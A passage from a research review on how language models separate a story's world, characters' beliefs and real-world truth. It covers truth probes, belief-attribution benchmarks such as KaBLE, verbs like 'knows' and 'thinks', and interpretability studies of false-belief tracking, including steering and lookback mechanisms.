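| Which river flows through the tower's city in the novel? | story | the prompt for Rome, memory for the Tiber |
| An accurate notice in the prompt says the tower is closed today. Is it really open? | reality | the prompt |

Minder and colleagues' items resemble the first two rows. In the third row, a model that relied only on the text could not name the river, and one that relied only on memory would name the Seine. In the fourth, a model set to follow memory would ignore the best evidence about the real world. If a prompt contained two novels that put the tower in different cities, a model set to follow the prompt would still need a way to choose which city to name.

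Minder and colleagues also report that both fine-tuning and the control seem to work better when the model can copy its answer from the text. For example, models did better when told that (5 + 1)/2 = 7 than when told that 5 + 1 = 8 and left to work out (5 + 1)/2 themselves. Stories constantly require this kind of inference. The evidence therefore supports a switch between following a text and ignoring it, which a model could use to help separate fiction from reality. To show that the switch selects between the story's world and the real one, researchers would have to test it on prompts that contain both a story and accurate information about the same subject.

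### Invented names and famous fiction

A story can also contain people and places that don't exist. A model's weights hold no information about newly invented ones, but may hold a great deal about famous ones. Ying and colleagues' truth probes, for instance, transferred from real facts to facts about Frodo.

An ordinary truth probe has to put every sentence on the true side or the false side, including "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which contains two made-up names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third category, "neither", and tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They trained three linear probes, each of which separates one category from the other two, and combined their rescaled scores z into probabilities:

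p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither))

Scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The method also learns which tokens carry the signal, searching only from the point where the sentence completes its claim.

Two-way probes often confidently classified the invented sentences as true or false, even when they could abstain. The three-way probe separated the categories much better and generalized better to new topics. Its directions for true and false were also far from opposite, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take as evidence that models represent truth and falsehood along more than one axis.

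Part of that result would follow from how they trained the probes. Suppose true sentences lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), so that truth and falsehood are opposites. Subtracting the average of the other two categories from each of these positions gives a direction of (1.5, −0.5) for true and (−1.5, −0.5) for false. Their cosine similarity is −0.8, not −1, because both directions also point away from the invented sentences.

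The third category, "neither", is different from fiction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose names that appear in no known fictional work, to imitate facts a model could not have learned, so their probe may respond to unfamiliar names. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" contains only familiar names and has a definite truth value both in the story and in the world. Within a story, "neither" would better describe statements whose truth the text leaves open.

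*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 models whether real facts, such as that Surat is in India, are true, false or neither. Before the question, the models were given 100 statements about either invented things or known fictional ones, such as Bikini Bottom, the underwater city from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. One set of invented names imitates the letter patterns of real-world statements, and the other imitates those of fictional statements. The retraction rate is the share of real facts that a model called true without the added statements but not with them. These are the median rates across the models.

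| Topic of the statements | Invented, real-world patterns | Invented, fictional patterns | Famous fiction | Famous fiction, only what is true in its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Word definitions | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The difference was smaller for a third topic, the uses of medicines. Sutradhar and Roger's fine-tuned models showed a similar contrast between new inventions and famous fiction.

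One possible explanation is that a model identifies Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon and keeps it separate from its knowledge of India, but has no cue to whether Staakess belongs to fiction or the real world. The results also fit Ravfogel and colleagues' proposal that a model relies less on its memory when text looks unlike known facts. A simpler possibility is that a list of unfamiliar names makes a model more likely to answer the next question with "neither", which Dies and colleagues counted as a retraction. The prompts did not label any of the statements as fictional, so the rates may be lower for a story that is clearly marked as fiction.

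Dies and colleagues also report retraction rates for truth probes, which stayed below 0.08 on every topic. For this experiment, they relabelled the statements as true and retrained the probe on the activations of separate sentences. They did not put the statements in the prompt, so the model processed "Surat is in India" exactly as before. The low rates therefore don't show that the models' activations remain accurate while their answers change. To test whether the list changes how the model represents "Surat is in India", the researchers would need to apply a frozen probe to that sentence after the model has read the list.

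## Sentences about what someone believes or knows

A prompt can mention a false location for the Eiffel Tower without telling a story by reporting what someone believes, as in "Anna believes that the tower is in Rome." The clause after "that" is worded like a plain assertion, but the sentence can be true even when the clause is false. How much the clause tells a reader about the world depends on the verb. Linguists call verbs such as "believe" and "know" attitude verbs because they relate a person to a proposition.

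| Sentence | Does the speaker accept that the tower is in Rome? | Does Anna? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna knows that the tower is in Rome | yes | yes |
| Anna doesn't know that the tower is in Rome | yes | usually not |
| Anna believes that the tower is in Rome | open | yes |
| Anna thinks that the tower is in Rome | open, often with a hint that it isn't | yes |
| Anna was told that the tower is in Rome | open | open |
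| Anna doubts that the tower is in Rome | open | no |

"Know" is factive, meaning it presupposes that the clause after it is true. The presupposition survives negation, so "Anna doesn't know that the tower is in Rome" still implies that the tower is there. "Believe" and "think" are non-factive. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) used this contrast to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. "The tower is in Rome" entails "The tower is in Italy", and so does "Anna knows that the tower is in Rome", but "Anna believes that the tower is in Rome" does not.

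A speaker who says that someone knows something is committed to its being true in the frame where the speaker is speaking. If a novel's narrator writes that Anna knows the tower is in Rome, then the tower is in Rome in the story, but not necessarily in the real world. If the narrator writes only that Anna believes it is in Rome, the tower may be in Paris even in the story.

### Users who report a false belief

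*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In some tasks, the model must judge whether a statement is true. Others test whether it can answer questions about a stated belief, such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is "yes" whether or not X is true. Similar questions concern the beliefs of a third person, such as Mary, and others concern what one person knows that another person knows.

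When users stated a true belief, the 15 models in the 2024 preprint confirmed that the user held it 92.1% of the time on average, but only 54.4% of the time when the belief was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and GPT-4's fell from 93.4% to 22.0%. When a third person held the false belief, the models' average accuracy was about 80.7%.

These scores are out of date, but a later version of the study, with 24 models, shows which problems were already disappearing. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) compares models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) with GPT-4o and later models.

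| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true facts | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy on false claims | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| How much less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop in accuracy for a third person's belief | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at rejecting false claims and had almost no trouble with Mary's false beliefs, but they were barely better at acknowledging the user's. If the models couldn't represent false beliefs, they would have had trouble with Mary's too. Steele and colleagues also found that frontier models made no errors on a harder third-person test, which asks what one character thinks another character wrongly believes.

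James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user says they believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks the model what fraction they believe humans use. The model responds with a request for clarification and an explanation that the idea is a myth. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the user. However, this model may have represented the user's belief correctly and still output a correction.

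### How the wording changes the answer

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested newer models on KaBLE's question about the user's own belief, using its 500 true and 500 false statements. They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose", "was told" and "am 80% confident". Ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered all 18,000 prompts.

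Averaged over the models, the gap between accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false ones was 50 percentage points for "vaguely remember", 49 for "am certain", 28 for "believe" and −14 for "seriously doubt". For expressions of the form "am X% confident", the five largest models were at least 73% accurate from 0% to 80% confidence. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true claims changed by less than 5 points.

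The result for "vaguely remember" may partly reflect the phrase's meaning. "Remember that" is normally factive, meaning it implies that what follows is true. A careful reader could therefore deny that anyone remembers something that never happened, but the scoring counts that answer as a mistake. Nguyen and Salim also found a clearly positive gap for expressions like "was told", which this explanation doesn't cover because people are often told false things.

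Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to "task confusion", in which the model checks the claim when the question is about the user. Another language model classified a sample of the models' written reasoning and found fact-checking in 42.9% of it. On false claims, accuracy was 25.1% when the reasoning included fact-checking and 75.8% when it did not. To test whether fact-checking causes the errors, they added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. These are the accuracies on false claims, in percent:

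| Expression | No instruction | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

One added sentence therefore removed most of the errors for ordinary belief verbs, which is strong evidence that the models could do the task. But the correct answer is always "yes", so an instruction that merely made models answer "yes" more often would also look like an improvement. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word "yes". Adding questions whose correct answer is "no", such as "I believe that the tower is in Rome. Do I believe that it is in Madrid?", would distinguish the two explanations.

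They did include such a control when they intervened on attention. As a model wrote its answer, they added a negative number α to its attention scores for the words of the claim. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of these scores, so α = −2 multiplies the claim's weights by about 0.14 before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. When the model was asked whether the false claim was true, and the right answer was "no", accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. A general bias towards "yes" would have lowered it further. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects, so attention to the claim can't be the whole explanation.

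### Confusing belief with fact, or correcting the user

If models treated "Do I believe that X?" as "Is X true?", they would answer "yes" more often for true claims, whatever the verb. The results for "believe" fit this prediction, but with "seriously doubt" models did worse on true claims. They may instead be responding to whether the user's attitude is reasonable, and so failing to confirm that the user doubts something true. This fits a tendency to correct users better than a failure to separate belief from fact. That tendency doesn't explain everything, because models should then also have failed to confirm that a user had 0% confidence in a true claim, and the largest models mostly answered those questions correctly.

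Ordinary conversational habits can also explain the difference between the user and Mary. People often say "I believe that the tower is in Rome" to make a claim cautiously, and a helpful listener responds to the claim. Someone who says "Mary believes that the tower is in Rome" is less likely to be inviting comment on where the tower is, and Mary isn't in the conversation to be corrected.

Current models are somewhat sensitive to the link between asserting something and believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, which is known as Moore's paradox. Overall, the models accepted these sentences more often than contradictions and less often than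 ordinary sentences, as people do. In another version, the speaker reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second half as a comment. Among models that reasoned before answering, this change raised acceptance by an average of 53 points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

However, the models may have reached their answers by recalling a rule. When asked what Robin could say if the evidence supported rain but Robin believed it was dry, they chose only "It is not raining". But when asked who might utter the paradoxical sentence, they included a speaker in that same position. The Qwen models and Haiku also named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

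Models also make the opposite error, in which someone else's belief affects their answer about reality. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe prompts in which James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although it is in New Jersey. A model may answer "Los Angeles" when asked about reality, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. They report both errors in GPT, Gemini, Claude and several open model families.

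An AI research agent they built looked for the causes in Pythia-1B, a small open model. Switching off one attention head reduced accuracy on what the person believes from 0.86 to 0.34, but accuracy on reality only from 0.78 to 0.71. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on reality to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief to 1.00. The perfect score suggests that these three heads normally keep the model from simply repeating the answer in the prompt, much like the heads that suppress copying in Ortu and colleagues' work. If so, a model could correctly report what James believes without representing James's mind.

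Given these results, a general inability to separate belief from fact is unlikely to explain the KaBLE errors of larger models, though it may contribute to those of small ones. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, and models told not to fact-check still failed to acknowledge about a fifth of the false beliefs.

### The hint in "thinks"

A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "thinks" instead therefore hints that the speaker is unsure or that Bo didn't go. Linguists call this weak implication an anti-presupposition.

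In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character, such as John, puts an object somewhere and another character moves it, while John either watches or is away. The passages end with "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". Models gave the old location more probability relative to the new one after "thinks" than after "looks for", whether or not John had seen the move.

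"Thinks" also made people more likely to choose the old location. In a regression on the answers of 613 participants, it multiplied the odds by about 2.8, an effect of 1.02 in log-odds. The median effect in the models was 1.08, and the human value fell at the 49th percentile of the models. Larger models showed a stronger effect. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in text could in principle be enough to produce the human bias, but people were more sensitive than any of the models to what the character had seen.

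*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) shows how large the bias can become. These percentages come from its table for OLMo 2, which gives accuracy on the same passages at the end of pre-training. The alternative to "thinks" is an action, such as going to get the book.

| Parameters | Away during the move, action | Away, "thinks" | Watched the move, action | Watched, "thinks" |
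|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| 7 billion | 4.2 | 56.2 | 100 | 68.8 |
| 13 billion | 54.2 | 93.8 | 89.6 | 18.8 |
| 32 billion | 83.3 | 97.9 | 75.0 | 35.4 |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gave the character a false belief in 81% of the cases where the character had watched the move. The same model would have scored 94% on a test that used only false beliefs and only the word "thinks".

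Kouwenhoven and colleagues also subtracted the activations for action endings from those for "thinks" endings in the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and used the difference as a steering vector. It worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to action endings raised accuracy when the character had been away and lowered it when the character had watched. Subtracting it from "thinks" endings did the reverse. The vector therefore affects the answer, but it may not represent the meaning of "thinks". "Thinks" endings already favour the old location, so the vector could just contain a preference for that location. They acknowledge that their evidence about attitude verbs comes from only two wordings.

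### What happens to the clause itself

None of these experiments shows whether "Anna believes that the tower is in Rome" makes the model represent the tower as being in Rome, or whether "knows" does so more strongly than "believes". *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) examined whether BERT could judge if an event described after a verb like these really happened, and concluded that it failed on pragmatics.

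The nearest evidence from inside a modern network is about how the model chooses an answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice exam questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models with about 7 billion parameters chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. Some, such as OPT and Pythia, do poorly on these exams, so their agreement doesn't always mean that the stated belief overrode something they knew. Claiming expertise made little difference, but changing "I believe" to "They believe" reduced agreement by an average of 13.6 points.

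To follow the choice through the layers, they converted each layer's activations into scores l for the four options and rescaled them:

decision score for x = (l_x − lowest l) / (highest l − lowest l)

If the options score 2, 5, 1 and 3, their decision scores are 0.25, 1, 0 and 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion made little difference in the first ten layers, but at about layer 19 the wrong option began to score highest. The correct option never scored as far above the others as it did without the opinion. This could happen because the model had come to represent the user's answer as true, because it was deferring to the user, or because the prompt had just mentioned the letter B.

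Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with "Alice thinks it is positive" is similarly ambiguous, since their probes may have detected only matching words. No published study seems to have applied a frozen truth probe to the same claim after "knows" and after "believes".

Such a study would need to avoid reading the probe at the end of Anna's sentence. The full stop there closes both the clause and the report, so a high score could mean either that the tower is in Rome or that Anna believes it. It would be better to add a separate statement, "The tower is in Rome", and read the probe at its full stop. The comparison could be "Anna wonders whether the tower is in Rome", which uses the same words without anyone accepting the claim. Negated reports would then help distinguish three things that the probe might track:

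| Report before the statement | World truth | What the speaker accepts | What Anna accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna knows | no change | higher | higher |
| Anna doesn't know | no change | higher | lower |
| Anna believes | no change | no change | higher |
| Anna doesn't believe | no change | no change | lower |

If r is the probe's reading after each report, two averages separate the speaker's commitment from Anna's attitude:

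speaker effect = ½[(r_knows + r_doesn't know) − (r_believes + r_doesn't believe)]

Anna effect = ½[(r_knows + r_believes) − (r_doesn't know + r_doesn't believe)]

If the readings were 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, in the order of the table, the speaker effect would be 0.3 and the Anna effect would be 0.2.

The prediction that the reading for world truth will not change applies only to facts the model has already learned well. The model could not have learned that Anna's spare key is in the blue drawer, so "knows" is good evidence that the key is there and should raise the reading. The study should include familiar truths, familiar falsehoods and claims that the model could not have learned. It could also vary the source of the claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) provides wordings that attribute the same answer to the user, a friend, an expert or a reference work.

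An interchange intervention could then test whether the verb's effect on the probe matters for the model's answers. Researchers would copy the activations at "knows" into the run with "believes", then check both the probe's reading and the answer to "Where is the tower really?" Comparing "knows" with "believes" would also extend Steele and colleagues' work on a selector that transfers between "believes", "reckons" and "is convinced", all non-factive verbs. With "knows", Anna's belief and the speaker's account of reality have to agree, so selecting either one would give the same answer.

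## How models track characters with false beliefs

A story can state a character's belief directly, as in "Anna believes that the tower is in Rome", but in many stories readers have to infer the belief from what the character has seen. Psychologists study this ability with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to test young children.

One such story comes from BigToM, a dataset that GPT-4 generated by filling in templates. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story and misses it in the other. The reader knows in both versions that the pitcher now contains almond milk.

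| Statement | True for the reader | True for Noor, if she saw the swap | True for Noor, if she missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes | no |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no | yes |

A model can answer questions about Noor's belief just by tracking what is in the pitcher if she saw the swap, but this gives the wrong answer if she missed it. Together, the two versions make a crossed dataset for truth in the story and truth according to Noor.

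### Probes for the character and the reader

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for both kinds of truth in two chat models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They gave each model a BigToM story followed by one of the two statements, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true for the reader, and another to predict whether it was true for the character. A third probe predicted both at once, sorting the statements into the four possible combinations.

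These are the accuracies of the best heads in Mistral, in percent, averaged over 100 random splits of the data:

| Label | Chance | Layer of best head | All stories | Character saw the change | Character missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 50 | 14 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Character | 50 | 10 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 76.2 |
| Both at once | 25 | 12 | 79.0 | 84.0 | 75.3 |

Many attention heads beyond the first few layers predicted the reader's label well, but most did no better than chance on the character's label, except for a group in the middle layers. DeepSeek showed the same bias towards the reader's view.

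The four-way result is weaker evidence than it looks. Let r be +1 if the statement is true for the reader and −1 if it is false, and let w be +1 if the character witnessed the change and −1 otherwise. The character's label is the product r·w. If a head's output contained r along one direction and w along another, the four combinations would lie at the corners of a square, and a four-way linear probe could identify each corner even if the model had never computed what Noor believes.

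The probe for the character's label alone is harder to explain this way. The two corners where the statement is true for Noor are diagonally opposite, so no straight boundary can separate them from the other two. At best, a straight boundary could cut off one corner and classify 75% of cases correctly, scoring 100% on one version of the stories and 50% on the other. The ten best heads all scored significantly above 75%, and the top one did about equally well on both versions. These heads therefore probably carry some information about the character's view itself.

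The reader's label marks what is true in the story, although Zhu and colleagues interpret it as the model's own belief, as does a later textbook-style account, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The model has learned no facts about Noor's pitcher, so truth in the story cannot conflict with what the model represents as true in the world. A story could separate a character's belief, truth in the story and truth in the world by moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome while Anna watches, and then to Madrid while she is asleep. Anna would think the tower is in Rome, the reader would know that it is in Madrid in the story, and the real tower would still be in Paris.

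### Steering towards the character's view

To find out whether the models use this information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the outputs of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes:

new output = output + α·σ·θ

Here θ is a probe's direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. They then asked three kinds of two-option questions: what the character believes given what the character saw, what the character will do next, and what the character believes given what the character did. The most effective direction came from the four-way probe and pointed towards "true for the character, false for the reader". The table shows accuracy in percent before and after steering along this direction.

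| Model | Question | Character saw the change | Character missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | belief from what they saw | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 |
| Mistral | next action | 92 → 88 | 30 → 41 |
| Mistral | belief from what they did | 91 → 61 | 22 → 44 |
| DeepSeek | belief from what they saw | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 |
| DeepSeek | next action | 77 → 75 | 48 → 60 |
| DeepSeek | belief from what they did | 64 → 54 | 50 → 66 |

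Random directions had almost no effect, and the direction for the character's label alone did not help Mistral either. Pushing against the reader's label raised Mistral's accuracy on the first kind of false-belief question from 33% to 49%.

Steering clearly changes the answers, but this doesn't show that the direction represents the character's belief. The direction could combine "false for the reader" with "the character didn't see", so that steering makes the model treat every character as unaware. That would raise accuracy when the character missed the change and lower it when they saw it, which is the pattern in the table. A bias toward the original contents would have the same effect, as with the "thinks" vector of Kouwenhoven and colleagues. On the first kind of question, the share of stories for which Mistral answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%, but DeepSeek's rose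 only from 37% to 38%.

The direction that Zhu and colleagues found for beliefs inferred from sight also helped with other kinds of questions. It raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on questions about a character's next action from 30% to 40%. On ToMi, a benchmark with much more schematic stories about people moving objects between containers, it raised false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

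### Model size, tuning and changes to the prompt

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to 12 models. They used Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with and without chat training, and six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They probed the residual stream instead of individual attention heads.

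Probes for the reader's label approached 100% accuracy, often from the first layers, and reached 95% even in the smallest model. Probes for the character's label did best in the middle layers, and their accuracy varied much more between models. They reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Chat training raised the best layer's accuracy by 20 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama, 11 in the 13-billion one and 5 in the largest.

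Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap between the two families to the amount of training text, since Llama 2 was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models' answers to false-belief passages, where more parameters helped only if the model was also trained on a lot of data.

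The 95% score in a 70-million-parameter model suggests that a simple cue can predict the reader's label. In these stories, the changed state is always the true one and is described after the original state. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the statement matches the contents mentioned last. Stories in which nothing changes would help to rule this out, but the probing data did not include them.

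To test how stable the representations are, the researchers varied the prompt in four ways:

| Change to the prompt | Character's label | Reader's label |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | less accurate | stays high |
| A statement from another story after it | less accurate in every model | falls slightly, to about 95% |
| "In the end" added to the statement | usually less accurate | stays high |
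| The story states Noor's initial belief | more accurate | stays high |

They conclude that models represent the reader's view robustly and the character's view in a brittle way. The four changes don't support this equally. The probe reads the last token, so when an extra statement is added, it reads the end of a sentence about something else. Telling the model that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk reveals the answer whenever she misses the swap. The random tokens and "In the end" are better tests, because neither changes what Noor believes by the end of the story. Schouten and colleagues found that garbled premises moved truth readings in a similar way.

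Bortoletto and colleagues used two controls for memorising. The first was the scrambled-label check that Belinkov describes. The probes' accuracy fell to chance, but this was almost guaranteed, because scrambled labels have no relation to the text and no probe could predict them for new examples. In the second, more informative control, they compressed the activations to the 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions along which they vary most. The probes usually kept most of their accuracy with far fewer dimensions than the original 4,096 or more. This makes memorising an unlikely explanation for the Llama results, but the probes could still rely on a simple feature of the text, which could also occupy a few dimensions.

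Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models with a vector that needs no probe:

v = average of [activation(story, right belief) − activation(story, wrong belief)]

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama chat model, adding v raised the share of stories with both versions answered correctly from 47% to 91%. When the model had to infer the belief from an action, adding a vector from the same training data raised the share from 31% to 87%. Accuracy on true beliefs also rose, from 84% to 97% on the first task, so v does more than push the model towards answering with the original contents.

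Some of the smaller gains mean less because the researchers chose the best layer and steering strength separately for each score. After steering, the untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 66% on true beliefs and 71% on false ones, but at different layers. Its best score for getting both right was 54%. Before steering, it scored exactly 44% on every measure of every task, which suggests that it always chose the same option letter.

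### Looking up a belief when the question arrives

Probes can show that a model represents Noor's view, but not how the model computes it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated the main experiments in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The stories in the CausalToM dataset are written so that researchers can change one element at a time. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about it. Some stories also include sentences about who can see whom. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 95% of questions correctly without these sentences and 92% with them. Most smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,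 for example, scored 72% without them and 31% with them.

The proposed mechanism depends on ordering identifiers, which are low-dimensional codes that mark a word as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second. For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the steps are:

1. As the model reads the story, it copies the identifiers of Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", next to coffee's own identifier. It does the same for Bob, the bottle and "beer".
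2. The question brings copies of the identifiers of Carla and the cup to the last token. Attention matches them with the pair stored at "coffee" and retrieves the identifier "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
3. The last token now holds "second drink" but not yet the word. Attention uses this identifier to find the matching drink in the story and retrieves "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

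In both lookbacks, the copy at the last token serves as a pointer and the copy in the story as an address. Attention compares them with a dot product, after separate learned transformations have turned the pointer into a query q and the address into a key k:

attention weight ∝ exp(q·k/√d)

where d is the length of these vectors. If the exponent is 6 for the matching address and 1 for the other, the match gets about 148 times as much weight. If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, his identifier and the cup's don't occur together at either drink, and the right answer is "unknown".

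This arrangement is useful when the question comes after the story. The model can label the story as it processes the text, then retrieve what it needs once the question is asked. Tang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for questions about boxes.

The most convincing test concerns the last step. In the original story the answer is "coffee", the second drink. A second story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so that its answer is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first, one layer at a time:

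| Layer of the copied vector | New answer | What the vector seems to carry |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | the identifier "first drink" |
| after 56 | tea | the word itself |

The model answers "beer", which is correct for neither question, because it looks up "first drink" in the original story. The vector must therefore contain a position and not yet a word. Exchanging the vector in later layers changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. Exchanging only a subspace of the vector had the same effects.

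In another test, the researchers looked for the addresses by swapping the vectors at the two drinks, using a story with its sentences in reverse order. The answer switched to the other drink, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. They also changed the identifiers where they originate, at the names of the characters and objects. This alone had little effect, because the address and the pointer both changed and still matched. When the researchers held the drinks' vectors fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the answer switched.

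A third lookback applies if Bob can see what Carla does. The model assigns a visibility identifier to the sentence that states this, and later tokens use a copy of it to retrieve information about Carla. To test this, Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character can't see what the other does and copied in activations from a version in which the first character can. The answer should then change from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the vectors of the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In between, neither was enough alone, but copying both worked, as expected if a pointer in one place has to match an address in the other. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model retrieves Carla's ordering identifier, which would then lead to the coffee.

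This evidence doesn't cover false beliefs. In CausalToM, Bob and Carla are sometimes uninformed, but any beliefs they have are correct, so these stories don't separate a character's belief from the truth in the story. The prompt also states the rules, including that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe.

Prakash and colleagues therefore ran some of the tests on BigToM, where Noor can be wrong. Copying the last token's vector changed Llama-3-70B's answer to the other milk in layers 33 to 51, close to the range in CausalToM. Swapping the visibility information between true-belief and false-belief stories also changed the answer as expected. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because BigToM stories are too irregular for the full set of tests. The steps may be general, although the subspaces that carried the identifiers differed significantly between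 the two datasets.

With three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models still answered correctly when no character could see another, but none did so consistently when the story described who could see whom.

With lookbacks, the model can retrieve Noor's belief when it is needed to answer a question, so it doesn't have to store whether each statement is true or false from Noor's standpoint. Steele and colleagues report that a belief retrieved this way ends up in the same subspace as one stated in the text.

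### Could shortcuts explain the results?

The psychologist Tomer Ullman objected in 2023 that success on false-belief tasks may not reflect any reasoning about beliefs. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, he made small changes to the stories that would not trouble a human reader, and the models' performance collapsed. A model might instead have learned that when someone leaves and an object moves, the expected answer is the old location. It might also repeat whichever location the text mentioned last, or copy the only one that fits.

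Several later studies control for these shortcuts. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 for their false-belief scenarios, in case the models had memorised them, and did not find them. The models could still have learned a pattern from similar stories. These scenarios, which Trott and colleagues also used to test 41 models, mention each location exactly twice. The first and last locations mentioned vary independently of what the character saw, so a model can't reliably get the answer by choosing either one.

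Steele and colleagues show why such controls are necessary. In their test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Qwen2.5-3B correctly named the colour Carol should think the cup is in 87% of cases, but its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when the painter Carol saw acted last, so it was relying partly on recency. Three models with about 7 billion parameters answered well in either order.

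Copying words from the text can also make a model appear to track beliefs. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text mentioned only one colour. When the text mentioned both the believed and the real colour, it scored 28%, below the 50% expected from choosing between them at random.

These controls apply to models' answers, but the probing studies lack most of them. BigToM's stories describe the original contents before the changed ones, so the right answer for a mistaken character is always the contents described first. The word "not" in "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk" also signals which version the model is reading. These shortcuts are less of a problem for Prakash and colleagues' evidence, because a rule such as "repeat the last drink" would not explain why a copied vector changes the answer to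 "beer". But they selected stories that the models already answered correctly and did not test altered stories like Ullman's.

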